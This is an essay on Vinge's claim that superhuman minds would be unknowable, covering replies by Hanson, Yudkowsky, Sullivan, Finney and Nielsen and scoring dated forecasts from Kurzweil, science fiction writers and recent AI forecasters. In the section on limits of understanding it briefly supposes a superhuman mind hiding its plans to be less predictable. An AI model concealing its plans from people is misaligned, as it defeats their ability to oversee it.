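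The track hypothesis depends on a superintelligence keeping its original values. Bostrom assumed that it would, unless its creators made a serious mistake. Yudkowsky (1998) expected almost the opposite in *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, a long reply to the other commentators. He thought that rising intelligence would wear away any goal without a rational justification, and he gave an 85 percent chance that beyond some level of intelligence rational goals were certain to win. He later abandoned this view. Still, two people who had thought hard about superhuman minds disagreed about whether such minds would keep their original goals, so a forecast that depended on the answer deserved little confidence.

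### Wall or fog

Hanson concentrated on Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish, objecting that it places all creatures on a single ladder of intelligence, where nobody can understand anyone much higher up. He thought there was instead one very important threshold, the ability to think abstractly and use general language. In his view, goldfish do not understand people because they have no abstract understanding of anything. People have passed the threshold, so they can learn about minds much more capable than their own.

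He added that people do not have to do this alone, since groups already understand and manage systems too complicated for any one member. He granted that the best understanding of new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet, but saw no reason why someone could not explain those concepts to people. He saw a view that "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" instead of Vinge's wall.

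Yudkowsky answered the point about groups with the example of six billion people who know a trillion words between them. They may still do worse than a machine that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out the concept of a letter. This is a good argument that having more people cannot always make up for a missing idea. But it also supports Hanson, because once someone has invented letters, a child of six can learn them. Like MacIntyre's wheel, the concept is hard to foresee but easy to teach. Hanson's argument therefore gives good reason to expect that people could follow much of a superhuman world if somebody explained it, but less reason to expect that they could describe it beforehand.

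Damien Sullivan took Hanson's position further with an argument from computer science. Alan Turing described an idealized computer, now called a universal Turing machine, that can carry out any calculation a computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do the same. Sullivan concluded that people could in principle understand anything a superhuman mind could. The two would differ as a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small memory, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

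Yudkowsky replied that carrying out a process is not the same as understanding it. A dog might learn to move the tokens of a Turing machine without understanding the calculation. He also imagined a process that no machine with fewer than 10¹⁸ internal states could reproduce. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, so it could hold a description of only small pieces of the process.

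Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about understanding, but it does not settle what people can predict. A large room contains about 10²⁷ molecules of air, far more than any brain could keep track of, yet a simple law gives the pressure when someone heats the room. Yudkowsky himself drew this distinction. He thought that the observable behavior of superhuman minds might follow a few simple rules even if the thinking behind it did not. However, a superhuman mind with a reason to hide its plans could deliberately make itself much harder to predict than a gas.

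Forecasters, unlike historians, also need their answers in time. A person who did one step of a calculation every second would need almost 32 years to reproduce what a computer doing a billion steps a second does in one second. Sullivan accepted that detailed understanding might be obsolete when it came and insisted that it would still be understanding, but obsolete understanding would not satisfy forecasters.

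Whether some thoughts are permanently beyond people therefore matters less for prediction than it first appears. On the forum LessWrong, the user DragonGod later asked whether a machine could think a thought that no human could ever understand, even in a billion years. One answer, in *why do people think humans are stupid*, was that people are free to ask this but nothing practical seems to depend on it.

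### What insects get right

Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, questioned the common claim that trying to understand posthumans is hopeless because they will be to humans as humans are to insects. Finney (1998) noted that insects probably do not understand anything, so their failure to understand people is not very informative. He thought it fairer to ask whether the methods insects use on the rest of the world also work on people.

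Animals can often predict something about people without understanding them. A butterfly's instincts amount to a simple model of the world, in which flowers are food and large moving animals are a threat. The butterfly therefore avoids people along with cows and birds, and it is right to do so, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived successfully alongside people for thousands of years without any idea of what a city is. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans, at a level people could understand, while missing nearly everything about posthuman thought.

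Finney's point refutes the claim that nothing at all is predictable, but it offers people little comfort. Insects do badly when people do something with no precedent in nature. A moth that steadies its flight by the light of the sky will circle a street lamp, and no instinct warns a beetle about a new pesticide. Insects' instincts also come from natural selection over a great many generations, many of them spent near people. People have not yet lived with superhuman minds for even one generation, so they would have to rely on reasoning rather than on instincts shaped by many earlier deaths.

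### Limits that apply to every mind

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable. He considered an event at least partly predictable if people had reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but polls showed that he very likely would. By this standard, Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world run by superhuman machines, since they could at least exclude some possibilities.

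The unknowability thesis requires that superhuman minds direct everything, which Nielsen also doubted. Very intelligent people do not always seek power, he argued, citing the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. People and bacteria could each be called the dominant form of life on Earth, because they mostly compete for different things. Machines might likewise take over some activity that people have never valued, and leave the rest of human life about as predictable as before. Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria. He suggested that superhuman minds might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, but worried that some "second and third rate superhumans" could stay behind.

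Physics already rules out many possibilities. According to relativity, a signal that traveled faster than light could also carry messages into the past, and physicists have strong reasons to think that neither is possible. People may be able to derive further limits from what they already know. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. This proof applies to superhuman machines even though nobody can say what those machines will look like.

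Mathematics sets limits too. Nielsen's example was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which the task is to find the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen complained in 1998 that almost none of the important questions about which problems computers can solve efficiently had been answered, starting with whether P equals NP (whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve).

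That question was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026), but AI systems had just answered a related one. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both come with versions for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are:

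determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

Even for larger tables, the formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. Yet the determinant of a table with 100 rows and 100 columns takes fewer than a million steps, while the best general method known for the permanent takes about 10³². At a billion billion steps a second, that would take about four million years. Before the proofs, nobody could rule out that a superhuman mind would find a shortcut that made the permanent nearly as easy as the determinant. Now forecasters can rule that out for any method that only adds and multiplies, because the number of steps it needs for the permanent must eventually outgrow every fixed power of the table's size.

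VP ≠ VNP concerns only additions and multiplications, so it does not cover methods that work directly on the digits of the numbers. Limits like these also have little bearing on what most people want to know. Nielsen called his own examples "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about the politics or economy of a world with superhuman minds.

Nielsen persuaded Vinge on one point. Vinge had once claimed, or let a character claim, that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively. In his reply, Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that no mind could reach.

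### Vinge's replies

Several commentators had attacked the word "unknowable", and Vinge answered them by reducing his position to two statements: superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technology kept advancing for another few years, and once it existed, progress would take forms "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He called this the mild form of his claim and considered it still very credible.

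He did not try to prove the strong form. He had only an intuition, not a "killer argument", against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way. He still leaned toward unknowability, but said that a more level-headed view like Hanson's had grown more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

One reason was that a superhuman mind might have a fairly ordinary self. Most of what happens in a human brain is unconscious, and the part that is aware of itself is probably small. Vinge imagined a creature whose self-aware part was also small, and no deeper than a person's, but made decisions using the results of an enormous amount of unconscious work. To an outsider, the creature would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Sullivan thought companies already worked somewhat like this, since a chief executive with an ordinary mind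 bases decisions on more preparation than any one person could do.

Vinge also attached a short essay from 1996 describing one possible posthuman world, in which billions of connected minds would join into one large self for a difficult problem and then break up into smaller ones. They would behave like bacteria, which pass genes between many kinds, so that even the losers in a competition can contribute to later solutions. They would also behave like companies, which merge and split, and whose knowledge often survives elsewhere after they fail. He introduced this as a "possible flavor of unknowability", and added a smiley to acknowledge the contradiction in describing something unknowable.

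The essay identifies a difficulty for Bostrom and Hanson, whose predictions mostly concern agents with lasting goals. If selves constantly merge and divide, it is unclear whose goals a forecaster should study. But Vinge's own comparison suggests that some prediction would still be possible, since economists predict some things about markets in which companies merge and fail every week. Sullivan remarked that if human beings dissolved into a soup of thinking abilities, a novelist would have nothing to write about, but an economist might see only a modest rise in output.

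On September 7 Hanson was mostly satisfied. He wrote that it was hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", that Vinge apparently did not mean "unknowable" literally, and that the main remaining dispute was how soon and how fast the change would come. Nine days later, after Vinge had posted his two statements to the list and said that they did not restrict what the posthuman world would be like, Hanson gave up. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept with an analysis behind it, but now Vinge seemed to him to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In another post that month, Hanson said he would be content with a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis.

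This complaint is fair to the mild claim that progress would become less understandable. Hardly anyone would deny that claim, and it is difficult to test because Vinge did not say how much less understandable progress would become. The complaint is less fair to Vinge, who had answered his critics honestly by giving up what he could not defend. Yudkowsky blamed the method. He thought the debate would come down either to how a specific machine would work, which people can investigate, or to "battling analogies", which nobody can resolve. At the end of the discussion, Mitchell Porter, another commentator, announced that he had settled the main questions by flipping a coin and that superintelligences would be incomprehensible.

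In a talk years later at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, Vinge still thought a Singularity within a few decades was the most likely outcome. The word "unknowable" reappears in the foundation's summary of the talk, as a description of what lies beyond the Singularity.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky later developed the idea of Vingean uncertainty, which keeps part of Vinge's claim and rejects the rest. His main account of it, Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, opens with Vinge's story of the rejection letter from Campbell. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* explains that observers of a more intelligent agent do not know which choices it will make or how those choices will achieve its goal, but they do know that it will achieve the goal.

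Chess is the standard example of how someone can predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. Suppose a club player rated 1,600 plays Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, rated 2,800. Under the rating formula, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in Carlsen's favor. Even if the club player knows Carlsen's style well enough to guess half of his moves, the chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

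Deep Blue shows that predicting a mind does not always require thinking as well as it does. An observer would need to play as well as Deep Blue to predict its individual moves, but not to predict the outcome of the game. In chess, greater skill even makes the outcome more predictable, because a stronger opponent loses less often by accident.

However, the club player knows that Carlsen is trying to win. If Carlsen had secretly decided to lose, or to keep both knights as long as possible, his skill would make a forecast of victory less reliable. Nobody knows the goals of a superhuman mind, so Clemmensen's objection about motives applies here too. A forecaster could instead predict that such a mind would seek things useful for almost any goal, such as energy and materials. Bostrom's expectation that a superintelligence would spread through space fits that approach. But such a forecast is much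 less specific than predicting checkmate, and some goals do not require expansion.

The agent's intelligence must also be able to affect the outcome. Competent tic-tac-toe players always draw, so even a superhuman player could not beat one. A similar problem arises when both sides are superhuman. Someone who watches a top chess program play a copy of itself knows each side's goal but has no reason to expect one to beat the other.

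A correct forecast of the outcome can still leave out what matters most to the person making it. The club player knows that Carlsen will win, but not which pieces will still be on the board at the end. Similarly, if people could predict that a superhuman mind would get what it wanted, they might still not know what would happen to them along the way.

Confidence about Carlsen also comes from experience, because his rating summarizes thousands of games against opponents whose strength had already been measured in other games. We have no comparable record for a mind that surpasses people at everything. Its early successes would provide some evidence, but only about the tasks it had tried.

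## How dated forecasts turned out

People have been predicting for decades when superhuman minds would arrive. Broderick's "Tearing Toward the Spike" collects several of these dates, including ones from Peter Cochrane, a research chief at British Telecom; Hans Moravec, a roboticist; and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who had turned to nanotechnology. The table compares these dates, Vinge's 1993 range and Broderick's own dates with events up to December 2026.

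| Forecaster | Date | Expected event | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2005 to 2020 | Singularity | Missed | No superhuman mind existed by 2020 |
| Vinge, as Broderick reports him | Around 2020, perhaps 2014 | Singularity | Missed | At least six years late |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Superhuman intelligence | Still open | Four years remain |
| Cochrane | As early as 2016 | Human-level machines | Too vague | Gives an earliest date but no latest one |
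| Moravec | 2010 | Machines that match the brain | Met for computing power, missed for ability | Supercomputers were fast enough by his estimate but could not think like people |
| Moravec | 2039 | Human-level machines | Still open | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | 2019 | An affordable computer as fast as the brain | Missed | Desktop computers were far too slow |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | Human-level machines | Still open | Not yet due |
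| Merkle | 2020 | Nanoassemblers | Missed | Nobody has built one |
| Broderick | 2030 to 2050 | The Spike | Still open | Not yet due |

Forecasts of raw computing power were the most accurate. Most participants at the 1992 workshop that Vinge describes agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Moravec later estimated that the brain performs about 100 trillion operations a second, a speed that the fastest supercomputer passed in 2005. Kurzweil's estimate was 200 times as high, and supercomputers passed that in about 2013. Both dates fall within the workshop's range. But computers did not reach human-level thought when they reached these speeds. Vinge had warned that the software would probably involve "lots of false starts".

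Vinge gave calendar years because a forecast that always lies thirty years ahead can never be checked. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for thirty years. Vinge also quotes a dated forecast from 1965, in which I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Twenty-six years after the century ended, no one had built one.

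Vinge's event does not seem to have happened by October 2026, though someone could argue that it had, because AI systems solved a famous open problem in mathematics that September. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour research tasks that the company's staff gave them in October. Vinge also expected "true technological unemployment" as the event approached, but there had been no large effect on employment by that month.

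### Nanotechnology and computing

Merkle and Moravec both expected exponential progress, but only Moravec had measurements of what he was forecasting. Engineers had tracked the speed and price of computers for decades. Nanoassemblers, machines that would build products atom by atom, did not exist even in crude form, so nobody could measure how fast they were improving.

Merkle based his date partly on computing. He admitted that nobody knew how long nanotechnology would take, but pointed out that computer parts had been shrinking steadily for fifty years. If this trend continued, they would reach the size of molecules between 2010 and 2020, and manufacturers would then need a way to place individual atoms.

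That argument identifies what chip makers would need to keep a trend going, but it doesn't show that anyone would invent it. The shrinking slowed. The smallest parts of a transistor are still tens of atoms wide, and manufacturers have improved chips by stacking parts and redesigning them, without assemblers. Physicists could already move single atoms in 1989, when a team at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 of them, but this did not lead to a series of steadily better machines whose progress a forecaster could have plotted.

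### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he reviewed the 2009 list topic by topic, along with predictions from his other books. By one of his counts, 127 of 147 predictions were correct, or 86 percent. That includes 12 he called "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Counting those as wrong lowers the figure to 78 percent.

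Independent volunteers rated the predictions much lower. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the 2009 list into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people he recruited himself rated 42 percent as true or weakly true. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, gave those ratings to 30 percent.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 predictions and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages in the last column.

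| Rating | 2009, first group | 2009, second group | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 67% |

One person made both sets of predictions in the same book, so they differ mainly in how far ahead he was looking. The results fit Broderick's claim that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. But two groups' scores for the 2009 list differed by 12 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the second group's score and the score for 2019, so some of the decline could come from a change of judges.

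The score also depends on how an assessor divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while most local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer complained that counting this as two predictions gave Kurzweil one miss and one very easy success. Conversely, one mistaken assumption can produce many misses. All 34 volunteers who rated the 2019 list agreed on only five predictions. They called all five false, and all five concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images and suits that reproduce the sense of touch.

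Some of Kurzweil's predictions were merely early, as his defenders say many were. For example, programs that transcribe speech or translate a conversation became good enough for everyday use only in the late 2010s. But lateness matters by Kurzweil's own standard. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he began studying rates of technological change because he thought bad timing was a major reason technology businesses failed.

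Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, judged only 7 percent of the Kurzweil predictions in a Wikipedia list to be accurate, a harsher assessment than any of Armstrong's volunteers gave. A supporter had cited the same list as evidence for the 86 percent figure. The size of the gap suggests that both percentages depend as much on the judge as on the predictions.

Luu argues that the errors arise because Kurzweil "rounds up" to make growth look faster than it is. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu found that it was rising by 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. For the prediction to come true, the worldwide rate would have had to more than triple.

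Kurzweil's prediction for computers contains the same error. He expected a machine costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars to perform 20 million billion operations a second by 2019. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion, which is 1,800 times too slow. In 2019, $6,000 would have bought about five graphics cards, which together performed roughly 500 trillion of the simpler operations that AI programs use each second, still 40 times too slow.

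Assuming ordinary exponential growth would have given a much better forecast. A good desktop computer in 1999 did about 2 billion operations a second. If that speed had doubled every eighteen months, it would have reached about 20 trillion by 2019, within a factor of two of the Apple machine. To reach Kurzweil's figure, it would have had to double about every ten months. Kurzweil wrongly assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking, so this failure is evidence against accelerating growth, not against extrapolation in general.

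### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Famous futurists are a biased sample because some became famous for predictions that came true. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to avoid this bias by studying people famous for something else. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three leading American and British science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century.

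Arb's researchers used only the authors' nonfiction. They collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the total, and extracted every prediction they could find. They rated each one as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The table covers predictions about events at least thirty years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. The last three columns give the percentage correct within each kind of prediction.

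| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Percentage correct | What technology can do | Effects on economy and culture | Rated difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 73% | 32% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 51% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 41% | 19% | 6% |

All three were better at predicting what technology could do than how it would affect the economy and culture. This supports Rosenberg's observation that people often misjudge the uses of an invention even after it appears.

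Some of the successes are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would study documents and read books on their phone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location, though in 1949 he had expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

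Karnofsky concludes that the record is mediocre but not hopeless. He had a reason to want this result, because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can predict so far ahead. But he publishes the full lists, so readers can check the scores.

The difficulty ratings are less reliable than the scores. Arb gave the highest rating to predictions it considered "prescient" and made without a trend to follow. It is hard to call a prediction prescient without knowing that it came true, which may explain why Clarke did better on the difficult predictions than on the rest, where he got about 45 percent right.

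The study also provides little evidence about timing. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned each one the average time horizon of its author's dated predictions. Only 18 predictions were difficult, purely technological, clearly dated and possible to score, and 11 of those were correct.

### Larger studies, and why they teach so little

The largest studies cover hundreds of forecasters. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared numerical methods with expert judgment, and also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, as Albright had found for Kahn and Wiener's list, but the reason was not clear from the data.

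The project began with 310 forecasts that the researchers could check. Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the article, then led an extension for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that her team drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than random guessing, but the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

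Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead and found little that he trusted. He even commissioned a further study from Mullins, but did not find its comparison with random guessing convincing either. He gives seven reasons why past forecasts are hard to learn from:

- Many are too vague to score.
- The facts needed to check them may be missing or unreliable.
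- Forecasters rarely state how confident they are.
- There is usually no simple method to compare them with.
- Forecasters often have little incentive to be accurate.
- Few studies can show why one forecast did better than another.
- Past forecasts may differ too much from those that people need today.

His examples show how much the wording matters. One 1964 forecast predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable". Another 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, a description that might include chess computers or might not fit any machine that existed by then.

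Precise forecasts can be easy to check but not very informative. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was about 3 percent too high. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, and it reached 380 five years later. Both quantities change slowly and had long records, so extending past trends in a straight line might have worked as well, and these results do not show that the forecasters had unusual foresight.

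The lack of a simple comparison is a serious problem because a forecaster who is right half the time may be brilliant or useless, depending on the questions. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found that forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 had "respectably high" accuracy. Karnofsky notes that two studies in Muehlhauser's survey found overall accuracy of 76 percent and 37 percent. Nobody can say which group of forecasters was better without knowing how hard the questions were.

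The political scientist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts questions with fixed answers and recording their probabilities. People often cite his work to show that expert predictions are no better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser checked and found a smaller decline in accuracy than he had expected. Few of Tetlock's ten-year forecasts, and none of his 25-year ones, had come due when he published his main results in 2005.

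### AI forecasts since 2022

Many recent AI forecasts avoid some of these faults by naming a test, a score and a date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on global risks. Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events, usually a few months ahead.

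The institute scored the early results in 2025. Four questions were about AI: three covered standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth covered a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school students. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts had given them 24.6 percent. AI systems achieved the gold medal score in July 2025, which the median superforecaster had expected in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

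A general distrust of technology does not explain these errors, since the same participants overestimated progress in making cheap hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

The institute later set up a continuing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, joined that August. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. These included his own forecasts, a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes very rapid progress.

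| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
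| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Solution of a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast was wrong by about 28 years. The problem was one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a foundation had offered a million dollars for a solution to each. Todd himself had given only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having original ideas.

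Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated progress, and they did so only slightly. Todd estimates that developments they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months. *AI 2027* was also among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as its scenario.

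Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total economic output or employment by late 2026. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in yearly AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

The results in the table are also related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent results would. A model that is better at reasoning will score higher on tests of mathematics and programming, complete longer tasks and attract more customers. Someone who misjudged how fast models would improve would get most of these questions wrong. The table is good evidence that people underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026, but weak evidence that they usually underestimate technology.

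### When a straight line misleads

Todd blames part of his error on thinking about test scores as if each percentage point were equally hard to gain. A score cannot exceed 100 percent, so it usually follows an S-curve. It is more natural to follow the odds, which are the number of questions a model gets right for each one it gets wrong. If the odds keep doubling from a score of 2 percent, the scores run:

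2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84, 91 percent

The first three doublings of the odds add 12 points, while the three from 25 percent add 47. A forecaster who watches the score sees little change and then a sudden leap, although the odds grew at a constant rate. A test score has a known maximum, unlike the number of lily pads on an unfamiliar pond, so forecasters could have used the right kind of curve from the start. They would still have had to estimate how fast the odds were doubling.

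METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, which has no ceiling. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. In March 2025 METR reported that the length at which models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a faster pace of about every four months since 2024. At an 80 percent success rate, the best model could manage tasks that take people about 15 minutes.

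Anyone could then have forecast the length for April 2026, fourteen months after that model's release. With a doubling time of seven months, it would grow fourfold, to one hour, and with four months, about elevenfold, to 2 hours and 50 minutes. The actual figure was 3 hours. The close match is partly luck, because METR revised its set of tasks in between, but the faster trend clearly did better than the panelists who expected 3 hours only at the end of the year.

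It was hard to know which trend to extend. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts of technology costs, but in this case the longer record gave a worse forecast because the pace of progress had changed. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, but it led him to underestimate how fast progress would be.

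Epoch AI, which makes FrontierMath, also combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score on this index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was above the trend and five points higher than the previous record of 169. At the old rate, a five-point gain would take about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score a week later, so the result was not limited to one company. Two scores in one month are too few to show whether the index has begun to rise faster or has only jumped temporarily.

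### Trends against experts

Simple extrapolation has recently predicted AI's measured abilities better than most expert judgment has. Forecasting itself is a particularly clear example. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated AI models' scores on its own forecasting test and projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the institute found AI models level with superforecasters in July 2026, four months before the central estimate. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time.

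Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says other people who extend trends had long expected a similar date, with AI passing the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

The best AI systems still seem roughly level with professional forecasters rather than ahead of them. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the professionals scored higher than every AI system.

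The earlier results in Wilson's series also show how badly a short trend can mislead. A negative score means the AI team lost to the professionals.

| Period | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In mid-2025, a line through the first four scores sloped downward. Extending it would have suggested that the AI team would fall further behind, but the team nearly caught up soon afterward. The institute's forecast used many more models and questions, so a few unusual results affected it less.

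Experts still have an advantage when there is no trend to extend. AI had solved no Millennium Prize problems before 2026, so extrapolating from past results would have given a forecast of zero forever. Forecasters had to judge whether progress on other mathematical tests would carry over to open problems. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that it would, and a well-known critic of AI called this "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but Todd describes him as one of very few, and a single success can't show that he had a method others could copy.

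Luu found that the more accurate predictors usually had deep knowledge of their subject and learned from their mistakes. In his example, chip engineers around 2000 already knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Teachers discussed this in undergraduate classes, although the trend in chip speeds showed no sign of it yet. But Luu chose his successful predictors from memory, and one of them scored 100 percent mainly by betting against other people's bold claims, so his comparison suggests what good forecasters have in common but is not a fair test.

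### Early or late

Every clear miss among the dates Broderick collected, shown in the first table, was too early, while nearly every miss among the recent AI forecasts in Todd's table was too late. Fye and colleagues found no tendency for forecasts to be too early or too late.

Part of the contrast comes from when people checked. Superhuman minds and nanoassemblers do not exist yet, so any predicted date for them that has passed was too early, and no forecast of them can yet be shown to be too late. A forecast checked before its deadline can be shown to be too slow, but not yet too hasty. For example, if someone scores a forecast for the end of 2026 in October and AI has already passed the predicted level, the forecast was too slow, but if AI is still below that level, it has two months left to reach it. Todd's revenue forecast is in that position.

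This can't explain errors as large as those for FrontierMath or the Millennium problem, which no result in the last weeks of 2026 could reverse. Another reason is that the forecasts concern different things. The dates from 2000 are for an end point that requires many separate advances, any of which could delay it. Most of the recent forecasts are for test scores that companies were already spending heavily to raise. The same person could easily underestimate progress on the tests and still expect the end point too soon.

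The results in the first table may also change in a few years. If superhuman minds appear in 2028, Vinge's range from 1993 will have been right and Broderick's earliest date will have been two years too late. If they have not appeared by 2031, both of Vinge's forecasts will have been too early.

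## What forecasters can still say

Most of the missed forecasts gave one date for one event. A forecaster who does not trust a trend that far ahead can still make weaker but useful claims. For example, they can rule out what physics forbids, give a range instead of a date, or work out what would follow if another event happened first.

### What physics rules out

In his 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, Broderick suspected that, apart from game theory and the laws of physics, nothing people had learned from history would guide them after the Spike. Light takes about 4.2 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun, and under relativity, no signal can travel faster. If someone sends a question there in January 2050, no answer can arrive before the middle of 2058, whatever people or superhuman minds invent in the meantime.

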